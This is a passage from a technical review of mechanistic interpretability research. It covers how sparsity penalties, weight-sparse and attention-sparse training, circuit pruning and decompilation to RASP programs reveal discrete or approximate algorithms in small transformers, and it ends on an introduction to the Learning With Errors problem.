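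This is a strong reply because weight decay has no preferred basis. A rough calculation also shows how weight decay can produce few frequencies. A wave's effect on the logits depends on a product of weights. In a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, that product is an input weight times an output weight. For a product of m, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when both weights equal √m, which gives 2m. A trainable embedding adds a third weight to the product. The smallest sum is then 3m^(2/3), with each weight equal to m^(1/3).

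Suppose that a network adding modulo 113 needs a margin of 10. The table shows the cost of reaching it with a single frequency, with the five that Nanda and colleagues found, and with all 56:

| Frequencies | Height of each wave | Cost with two weights | Cost with three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,470 | 12,940 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 4.15 | 41 | 39 |
| 56 | 0.177 | 20 | 53 |

A single frequency incurs a very large weight decay penalty in both cases because its margin is so small. With two weights in the product, the penalty is lowest when the network uses every frequency. With three, the five frequencies incur a smaller penalty than all 56, because many small waves are penalized more than a few large ones. This calculation leaves out the details of the MLP layer and attention, but it could explain why McCracken and colleagues' networks learned far fewer frequencies once they had a trainable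 embedding. A second hidden layer had the same effect, as one would expect if the extra layer also lengthens the product.

Weight decay favours a few waves without being designed to, but the number depends on the architecture and the learning rule. Sager and colleagues used a modified rule to train networks to add modulo 31, and these networks relied on more frequencies than those trained with the ordinary rule. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports waves in networks that read their inputs one at a time.

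The number of frequencies also affects how accurately a network can integrate numerically. If 512 neurons share five frequencies, each frequency gets about 100 neurons. If they share 56, each gets about nine, which is too few to estimate each integral accurately unless their phases are very evenly spaced. Weight decay favours few frequencies, so it can make each estimate more accurate. A penalty that removed neurons instead would make the integration coarser. None of these penalties pushes intermediate values to be discrete, so a sparser network is not necessarily more symbolic.

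### Forcing one feature onto each neuron

Researchers can also apply a sparsity penalty to their description of a network without changing the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations at several layers from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A neuron usually receives contributions from several active features, and the paper adds a penalty that discourages all but the largest contribution.

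The main test used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. Without the penalty, the largest feature accounted for an average of 30% of a neuron's feature norm, which is the total size of the features' contributions. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. At a share of 92%, the reconstruction error was only 25% higher than without the penalty.

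With a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, the reconstruction broke down once the share went above about 60%. The explanation in *Interactions between crosscoder features* is that each neuron needs at least a sine and a cosine, which carry independent information. For example, suppose a neuron has a phase of 30° and the midpoint of the two inputs lies at 50°. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, the neuron receives

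cos 80° = cos 50° cos 30° − sin 50° sin 30° = 0.557 − 0.383 = 0.174.

The cosine feature accounts for 59% of the total size of the two contributions. Keeping only that feature would raise the neuron's input from 0.174 to 0.557, more than three times the correct value.

A crosscoder could avoid this problem by giving every neuron its own feature, a wave with exactly the right phase, but the neurons have so many different phases that far more features would have to be active at once. As with L1 on the weights, the result depends on which building blocks the description may use. This penalty cannot have created the structure found in the addition network, though, because the network had finished training before the crosscoder was applied. The breakdown is therefore evidence against describing each neuron as a detector for a single feature, and it fits Yip and colleagues' account of numerical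 integration.

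## Transformers trained with few weights or few attention links

Weight decay and L1 penalties discourage connections but don't limit how many a network can keep. A stricter approach is to set nearly all the weights to exactly zero during training, or to remove nearly all the attention links between tokens. The resulting networks are easier to read, and some seem to follow rules that a programmer might write. But a numerical approximation can also have a simple, readable circuit diagram, and the diagram may leave out much of what the network does.

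### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and usually fell steadily over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

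Even a sparse network does many things at once. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The search has four steps:

1. Leave the trained weights alone and attach an on-off switch to every node.
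2. Whenever a switch is off, replace the node's activation with its average over the training data, so that it no longer responds to the input.
3. Adjust the switches to minimise the loss on the task plus a small cost for each node that stays on.
4. Choose the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

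The circuits in the sparse transformers were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense transformers that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

The factor of 16 is based on edge counts, which favour sparse networks. A dense network has 100 edges between ten channels and the ten neurons that read from them, because hardly any of its weights are exactly zero, while a sparse network might have ten. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but they don't prove that the network uses fewer intermediate quantities.

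Among networks with the same total number of weights, sparser ones have smaller circuits but predict code less well. Making a network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights both shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and their sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. A review from late 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists both the limit on scale and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

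### A circuit that counts brackets

One of the 20 tasks is to close a Python list. A flat list needs one closing bracket and a nested list needs two. Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit for this task by hand and describe how it works:

1. Detection. The embedding of the open-bracket token writes to three channels, and a later channel adds them up. This step is a discrete rule, because the result depends only on whether the token is an open bracket.
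2. Counting. An attention head in layer 2 gives every token so far about the same weight, so it computes the average of the detector over the whole text. The result, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth, is a graded quantity.
3. Thresholding. A head in layer 4 compares the list depth with a fixed cut-off. It produces a clear signal for nested lists and almost nothing for flat ones, so a graded quantity becomes a nearly discrete one.
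4. Output. The signal raises the logit of the double closing bracket.

The cut-off in the third step comes from an attention sink, a learned score that absorbs attention without passing on any information. The tokens get 0.7% of the head's attention when their combined score is 5 below the sink's, and 99.3% when it is 5 above. In between, the head's output varies smoothly, so the cut-off is steep but not perfectly sharp.

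The second step is the weak point, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Here is an invented example in which the detector gives 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, and the cut-off is 0.07:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the circuit adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two |
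| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing a stray open bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the network made them. Both the unpruned network and dense networks of similar ability failed on long nested lists. These results are strong evidence for the interpretation.

The circuit is also good evidence that the network does not count symbolically. Symbolic counting would add 1 for every open bracket and subtract 1 for every closing one, which works for a list of any length. In the network, two lists with the same nesting depth but different lengths produce different values for that depth. The circuit is better described as a heuristic that works on lists of a familiar length.

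The circuit for closing a quotation, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, is closer to a discrete rule. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's sign, which determines the closing mark. The network therefore has both kinds of circuit, and sparse training made both readable.

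Gao and colleagues also tested whether circuits were discrete by forcing every node to take one of only two values. Many circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. Circuits from larger networks tended to work better under this restriction when the number of nonzero weights was held fixed. When the total number of weights was held fixed instead, sparser networks had smaller circuits, but these, if anything, worked less well under the restriction.

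### Two-digit addition

Sparse attention gives a more familiar-looking algorithm. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, limit the links between tokens instead of the weights. Ordinary attention never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so a little information can leak from everywhere. Their method adds a gate to each link. The gate from token j to token i opens with probability

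σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

and qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key, the lists of numbers that an attention head uses to match tokens. A closed gate passes on nothing, and an open one passes on the usual attention-weighted information. Training penalises the expected number of open gates.

Draye and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to add two-digit numbers written as separate digits. One had ordinary attention and the other had gates. Both added correctly, but the ordinary network spread information about every token across nearly all positions, and its attention patterns showed no recognisable method.

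The sparse network's attention patterns look like addition as taught in school. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the matching digits of the two inputs. In the second layer, it attends to the carry, but only when there is one. For 47 + 38, the units digit of the answer would attend to 7 and 8 in the first layer, and the tens digit to 4 and 3. In the second layer, the tens digit would attend to the carry from 7 + 8 = 15.

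This is the clearest case of sparsity producing a recognisable procedure, but the evidence covers only where information travels. Draye and colleagues show attention patterns for a few sums and don't examine how the network turns 7 and 8 into 5 and a carry. It could use a lookup table with 100 entries, or waves like those in the networks for modular addition. The gates are also discrete by design, so each link will be either open or closed even if the network processes the information it collects in a graded way.

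The sparse network's patterns also do not show how the ordinary network adds. Draye and colleagues compared circuits in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, before and after further training in which gates closed all but 0.22% of its attention links. The model's loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. On two tasks, 40 to 50% of the most important attention heads stayed the same, but only 5 to 10% of individual links matched, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues accept this because they want training to reorganise the computation into a simpler form rather than preserve it.

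The method also works on a larger model, OLMo-7B, which kept 0.44% of its attention links with a small increase in loss. Across the tasks tested on the two models, sparse circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links.

### Do the pruned circuits describe the network?

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments on networks trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse networks had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the difference was less clear on the third. Drori counted nodes, so this result does not depend on sparse networks having fewer edges. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four further tests suggested that they often misdescribe the networks.

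Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The original task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went out" with the pronoun that matches the name. In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No network would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a task that the network doesn't do.

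In another case, the original network's attention head attended strongly to the name, as expected. The pruned circuit lost this pattern and attended equally to every token, but it still worked because the nodes it kept were active mainly on names. The information reached the pronoun differently in the full network than in the pruned circuit.

Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One was positive for male names in the full network but negative for female names in the pruned circuit. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. Labels that researchers give to nodes in a pruned circuit may therefore be wrong for the full network.

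The last test used sentences with two people, in which the correct pronoun matches the first. During pruning, the two always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun. The full network gave the correct pronoun 81% probability on average in these cases, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule.

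Layer normalisation is part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the remaining activations, and layer normalisation scales them back up, which makes the few nodes left look more powerful than they are. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full network's values, he needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling made circuits from a larger network generalise better to people of the same gender, but circuits from a smaller network generalised worse. A search over thousands of nodes can also switch off important ones whose effects happen to cancel.

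Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test, and that their circuits met a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, on only some tasks. Causal scrubbing requires activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable, as discrete states also would. They argued that their method was still unlikely to make networks look too interpretable, because unnatural activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than help it, but Drori's nonsense task seriously weakens that argument.

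The comparison is not quite fair to the original method, because Drori replaced the removed nodes with zeros instead of averages. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun. Drori also criticizes only the pruning, not sparse training. The bracket circuit has better support than most, since it correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned network.

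Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs and compared dense networks with sparse ones, in which 75% of the weights were zero. The groups of connections in the dense and sparse networks' circuits overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance. The most important attention heads seemed to match well, but not when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. They found one sign of modular, rule-like structure in the sparse networks, where some nodes belonged only to the circuits for proofs that combine several rules. Removing these nodes hurt performance on those proofs but had little effect on proofs that use a single rule.

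### Pruning a network after training

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether setting weights to zero in an ordinary trained network is enough to make its computation simpler, which would let researchers skip sparse training. The network was a vision transformer, which classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, then trained the pruned versions further to recover some accuracy.

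The weights became more modular, splitting more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. Zhang's measure of modularity rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%. Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 kinds of object to find out whether the network's decisions also became simpler.

Zhang's method addresses several of Drori's concerns. It trains each circuit to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. It prevents layer normalisation from amplifying the nodes that remain. It also trims all the circuits until they match their networks to the same degree, because a circuit that matches less closely can be smaller.

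| | Dense | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Average circuit size, share of surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The pruned networks' circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense network's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the networks. They had slightly more nodes, though without the correction for layer normalisation they could have appeared to have fewer. The average circuit had about 11,000 nodes in every version, so none resembles a short program.

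Zhang also checked that the circuits were meaningful. Removing 70% of a network's weights without retraining it lowered its accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights that belonged to the dense network's alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92%. Across all 100 kinds of object, restoring a circuit's weights reversed 93% of the drop in the probability of the correct answer, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

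Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparsity if it is constrained to be sparse during training, whereas pruning only removes parts of a computation that has already formed. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits. But their networks processed code instead of images, and Zhang did not test vision transformers trained with sparse weights from the start. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) may offer a third way to get smaller circuits. It rewrites a trained language model's weight matrices in terms of sparse factors. As Zhang notes, this creates new units instead of keeping the old ones, and it gives smaller circuits.

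### One weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problems with pruned circuits is to study individual weights instead of extracting a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask whether a short description is enough to predict when a single weight matters, across all the text the network handles.

Researchers set a weight to zero and record the passages where the network's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes short Python functions meant to identify them, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight only where a function is true must undo at least 75% of the damage caused by removing it everywhere, which shows that the function covers most of the places where the weight matters. Restoring it only where the function is false must undo no more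 than 25%. The function also can't be true at more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions that apply almost everywhere.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only at *import* and *from* leaves an increase of 0.00004, the function accounts for 90% of the effect. The stricter of two tests on new text required a function to hold up reliably across ten separate samples:

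| Network | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures cover only nonzero weights, so the zeros in the sparse networks don't improve their results. In the sparse networks, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the stricter test. The gap between sparse and dense networks is convincing and doesn't depend on finding the right circuit. Still, most nonzero weights had no reliable description even in the best network.

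One neuron in the Python network responds to numbers. Some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, so the neuron combines several narrow rules rather than using one general rule.

These descriptions look symbolic partly because the method allows only true-or-false functions. A function can correctly identify where a weight matters without describing what the weight computes, and the weight may contribute a graded amount. The functions are also closer to local heuristics than to the steps of a general algorithm. They rarely depended on anything beyond two or three neighbouring tokens, and none tracked anything over a longer passage, such as whether a quotation was still open.

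### Few active neurons

Researchers can also limit how many neurons are active at once while leaving the weights dense, but any neuron can then still affect any neuron in a later layer. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that limiting the weights instead guarantees sparse interactions between neurons, but training then takes a lot of compute.

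Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, but for each token only the eight with the largest activations contribute to the layer's output. To test whether the neurons are interpretable, they had another language model describe each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new passages. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted stories equally well, 66.7% for neurons in a dense model of the same width, and 50% for random guessing.

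The circuits were small too. For a sentence in which a hungry character goes looking for something to do, the model gave the next word "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. Some responded to words in the sentence, one represented hunger, and others promoted verbs. When Korznikov and colleagues forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. In 15 more examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

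Removing the eleven neurons left "eat" with about a fifth of its original probability, so the rest of the network can partly make the same prediction. Each circuit also explains only one sentence, whereas a symbolic rule would have to cover every sentence about a hungry character. Although the set of eight active neurons is discrete, each neuron's activation can be any positive number. Two inputs can activate the same eight neurons at different strengths and lead to different predictions, so a list of active neurons does not fully describe the network's state.

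## Tasks on which discrete rules have been recovered, and tasks on which they have not

In the experiments on modular addition, each number is a single symbol, so the network has no digits to add column by column and nothing to carry. Other tasks, such as adding long numbers or copying a list, have steps that a network could follow. Researchers have recovered discrete rules from networks trained on some of these tasks, but on others the networks learned partial rules or rough estimates.

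### Adding digit by digit

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained 46 small transformers, of which 16 learned only addition, 7 only subtraction, and 23 both. Each network handled numbers of one fixed length, between 5 and 15 digits, and wrote its answer from left to right. This order makes addition harder because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts in the last column.

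The procedure they found deals with this by putting each column into one of three classes. A column that adds up to 10 or more definitely produces a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less definitely doesn't. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. Here is how this works for 43152 + 26849:

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
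| Digits | 4 + 2 | 3 + 6 | 1 + 8 | 5 + 4 | 2 + 9 |
| Column sum | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Produces a carry? | no | possibly | possibly | possibly | yes |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of the answer | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To write the 7 in 43152 + 26849 = 70001, the network has to compute whether the thousands column produces a carry. The thousands, hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9, so each produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. The units column adds up to 11, so all four columns produce a carry. If the second number were 26847, the units column would add up to 9, no column would produce a carry, and every digit of the answer would change, giving 69999.

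Long carries like this are rare because only ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. A carry runs from the units through all the other columns in about one in 22,000 random five-digit sums, so Quirke and colleagues added extra examples of them to the training data. A one-layer network, which could pass a carry through two columns but not three, still got about 1.3% of its sums wrong. A two-layer network for numbers of the same length made no mistakes in a million sums. Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes per million questions for each operation. Only two of the seven subtraction-only networks were this accurate.

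Quirke and colleagues tested whether four of the networks follow the procedure by copying internal activations from one question into another and checking whether the answer changed as the procedure predicts. In a six-digit network that both adds and subtracts, for example, copying the output of three attention heads that deliver the borrow changed the digit every time, while matched control swaps never did. Copying just one of the three had almost no effect, because the other heads carried the same information. In an eight-digit network of the same kind, a single head was mostly responsible for delivering the borrow.

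They also tested the MLP layers that combine the carry with the column sum by gradually moving the carry signal from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value. The output switched abruptly from one state to the other. This is the study's best evidence for a discrete state, because a digital logic gate restores its signal in the same way. It also goes further than the evidence from the sparse two-digit adder, which covered only where the digits travel.

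The explanation is still incomplete. An automated search found the same basic components in 27 networks, but only four have been tested closely. No test has identified a single head that picks out the deciding column. In networks for 10 to 13 digits, the "carry" and "no carry" signals lie closer together, which makes it harder to trace where the carry comes from.

The researchers had originally mapped each network by removing one component at a time, which missed some of the attention heads that deliver the borrow. When they kept only the mapped components, the networks got some digits of subtraction answers wrong. Restoring about ten missing components brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%, while restoring randomly chosen components made little difference until they had restored about 80.

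Some networks also combine the procedure with a heuristic. One network that adds and subtracts uses the first digit of the first number to predict the sign of the answer, since a number starting with 8 or 9 is more likely to be the larger one. This prediction is sometimes wrong, which makes very high accuracy harder to reach.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Finding the carry procedure took a lot of manual work. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) introduces a largely automatic method for turning a trained transformer into a short program.

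Sun and Toneva wrote their sorting and counting programs in RASP, a language in which every variable has one value for each position in the input. A program starts with two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions. A "select" operation determines which positions each position reads from, as attention does. An "aggregate" operation combines the values at those positions, and an elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, a program can give every position a copy of the previous token by selecting the position one step back and aggregating the tokens.

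Researchers could already convert RASP programs into transformers, but going in the other direction is harder. Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP, in which attention weights come from a softmax, as they do in a real transformer. Their method has four steps:

1. Rewrite the whole transformer as a D-RASP program. Each route that information can take through the network gets its own variable. For example, a head in the first layer can match tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, or positions with positions, so it needs four select operations.
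2. Prune the program. Attach a gate to every connection and train the gates to keep the program's predictions close to the network's while closing as many gates as possible. A learned constant replaces whatever a closed gate removes.
3. Simplify what is left. Try to replace each learned matrix or function with one from a library of simple operations, such as "same token" or "previous position". Push the entries of the remaining matrices towards zero and then towards whole numbers.
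4. Compare the program with the network on random inputs. The two match on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position that counts towards the training loss. The method succeeds if they match on at least 90% of inputs.

The rewritten program is exactly equivalent to the transformer if each layer normalisation can be replaced with a fixed linear operation. In practice this replacement is only approximate, and it is often the step that fails.

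The rewritten program can also be enormous. A network with four heads per layer starts with two variables, and each layer multiplies their number by ten, so after four layers there are 20,000. The select operations compare variables in pairs, so their number grows even faster. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent token in a string translates into 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues avoid writing all of these out by pruning large groups of connections first. The pruned program has three lines, which in their notation look roughly like this:

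```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has an empty selector, so it gives every token the same weight and calculates each token's share of the string. In the string b a c a a b, for example, a has a share of 0.5, b 0.33 and c 0.17. The second line uses these shares as the logits, and the third converts them into probabilities, so the program picks a. A one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program.

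### Which networks became short programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on the longest inputs, those with 101 to 150 tokens. The tasks included 11 algorithmic ones, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For a formal language, the network has to predict which tokens are allowed next. The table covers the network that generalised best on each task:

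| | Generalised | Generalised and became a short program | Did not generalise | Did not generalise but became a short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with many repeated tokens, adding binary numbers, and computing parity (whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones). Five of the formal-language networks generalised but depended on layer normalisation in a way that no fixed linear operation could reproduce.

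This pattern is strong, but other experiments in the same study found exceptions. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, and the method produced programs for a few networks that did not generalise. One task interleaves three strings of bits and asks for the most frequent bit in each. The method produced programs for two of the networks trained on this task, although none of the ten generalised. On another task, all ten networks generalised, but the method produced short programs for only seven of them.

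The comparison also makes it harder to turn a network that doesn't generalise into a program, because the program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including long ones on which the network's answers may be erratic. Huang and colleagues therefore retried six such networks using only input lengths from training, on which the networks were nearly perfect. Three could now be turned into sparse programs that matched them, but the other three still could not. So some networks have a simple method that works only up to a certain length, and others reach nearly perfect accuracy without any simple method that this technique can find.

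All ten networks trained from different random seeds to find the most frequent token yielded the same program, even though their pruned connections formed seven different graphs. This is also some evidence in favour of the programs. The program doesn't specify which head or layer performs the computation, so it captures what these networks have in common better than a circuit diagram does.

### Whole numbers represented by averages

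The programs look symbolic, but their variables are usually real numbers. In the program for the most frequent token, a variable holds each token's share of the string instead of its count. If two tokens' counts differ by one in a string of 150, their shares differ by less than 0.7 percentage points. The program would still be right in exact arithmetic, but this margin shrinks as the string gets longer, so a network with small errors will eventually choose the wrong token. The one-layer network was 100% accurate on the lengths used in training and 98.4% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 tokens.

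The program for nested brackets shows how averages can nevertheless represent whole numbers. It handles strings with a nesting depth of up to four. It calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins the string. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as a unit:

| Tokens so far | Opening | Closing | Share of opening minus share of closing | Share of the marker | Depth |
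|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 100 | 51 | 48 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 |

Dividing the difference by the marker's share gives the depth for strings of any length. The program allows another opening bracket only if the difference is less than four times the marker's share, and allows the string to end only if the difference is zero. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found also averages the brackets, but it failed on long lists because it had nothing like the marker's share to turn the average into the equivalent of a count.

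Other programs contain steps that are closer to discrete. The program for copying a list in which no number repeats first gives every position a copy of the previous token. It then finds the position whose previous token equals the current token. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23, it finds the 6, because 23 comes just before it in the list. The library versions of these select operations use scores so large that the softmax gives almost all the weight to one position.

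At each step of the sorting program, attention gives more weight to the smallest numbers that are larger than the current one, which produces a mixture of several candidates. An elementwise operation then keeps only the strongest candidate. Like rounding, this removes the error in the mixture before the program writes the next number.

Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a restricted form of D-RASP can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a dialect that uses only counts and true-or-false values. The restricted form rounds its intermediate results to a fixed number of binary digits, does not use positions and has suitably limited weights. The theorem shows that a program with softmax averages can have an exact symbolic equivalent, but it does not establish that the original trained network, with its small errors, is exactly equivalent to a symbolic program.

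A 90% match rate also allows the program to give a different answer from the network on up to one input in ten, although the successful programs averaged 95%. The standard is stricter for tasks with long answers, because a single different token counts as a mismatch. If an answer has 50 tokens and token mismatches are independent, a 90% match rate requires agreement on about 99.8% of tokens. The comparison covers only the predictions, so the program and the network could have quite different logits.

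The simplification step makes some programs look more discrete than the networks they came from, because it favors matrices with whole-number entries. Huang and colleagues checked this for the copying program and found similar but less clear-cut patterns in its matrices without the library operations. Library operations replaced only 34% of the select operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. A person still has to look at the inputs and outputs to understand the rest.

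### Greatest common divisors from a list

*Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (Charton, 2023) describes networks that follow discrete rules but solve only part of their task. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 84 and 90 is 6. Charton trained four-layer transformers to calculate the GCD of numbers up to a million. With numbers written in base 10, the network was right for 84.7% of random pairs, but it correctly predicted only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100.

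The network behaved as though it had a list of divisors and always gave the largest one on the list that divides both numbers. In base 10, the list contained the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. These are some of its answers:

| True GCD | 1 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

Accuracy can be high despite such a short list because small GCDs are very common. The probability that two random numbers have a GCD of k is about 0.61/k², so 61% of pairs have a GCD of 1. The 13 GCDs on the list cover about 84% of all pairs.

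Which GCDs the network learns depends on the base in which the numbers are written. In base 10, the last few digits are enough to decide whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3. The network learned 38 of the first 100 GCDs in base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, but only two in base 31.

More training sometimes adds to the list of GCDs the network recognises. In one run in base 1,000, the network stopped improving for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within about five epochs, and it soon learned multiples of 3 too. Including more small numbers and more large GCDs in the training data raised the best total to 91 of the first 100 GCDs.

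This method is best described as a collection of partial heuristics, because its rules are discrete but each works only for certain divisors. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, instead finds any GCD by repeatedly taking remainders. The network's method does not behave like a numerical approximation either, because its error hardly shrinks when the network gets larger. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3% for a network with fewer than 300,000 weights and 93.4% for one with 714 million.

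Charton inferred the list from the network's inputs and outputs, without examining its weights. Evidence of this kind is normally weak, but it is stronger here because the list correctly predicts the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. It is not known how the network represents the list or tests the digits.

The pattern changed when Charton made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training. In one base-10 run, accuracy fell from 81% to 6% between consecutive epochs, although the network still got 14 GCDs right. It still sorted most pairs into the same groups but changed its answer for each group. Pairs whose GCD was not divisible by 2 or 5 got the answer 1 in the first epoch and mostly 11 or 19 in the next.

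### Recovering a secret without getting the sums right

Learning With Errors (LWE) is a mathematical problem on which many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers are based. There is a secret list of numbers, s. An attacker sees many random lists a, each with a number

b = a · s + e mod q,

where a · s means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, e is a small random error, and q is the modulus. Take q = 17, s = (0, 1, 1, 0) and a = (5, 12, 9, 3). The entries of a that count are 12 and 9, which add up to 21, or 4 modulo 17. With an error of −1, b is 3. The attacker's task is to work out s.

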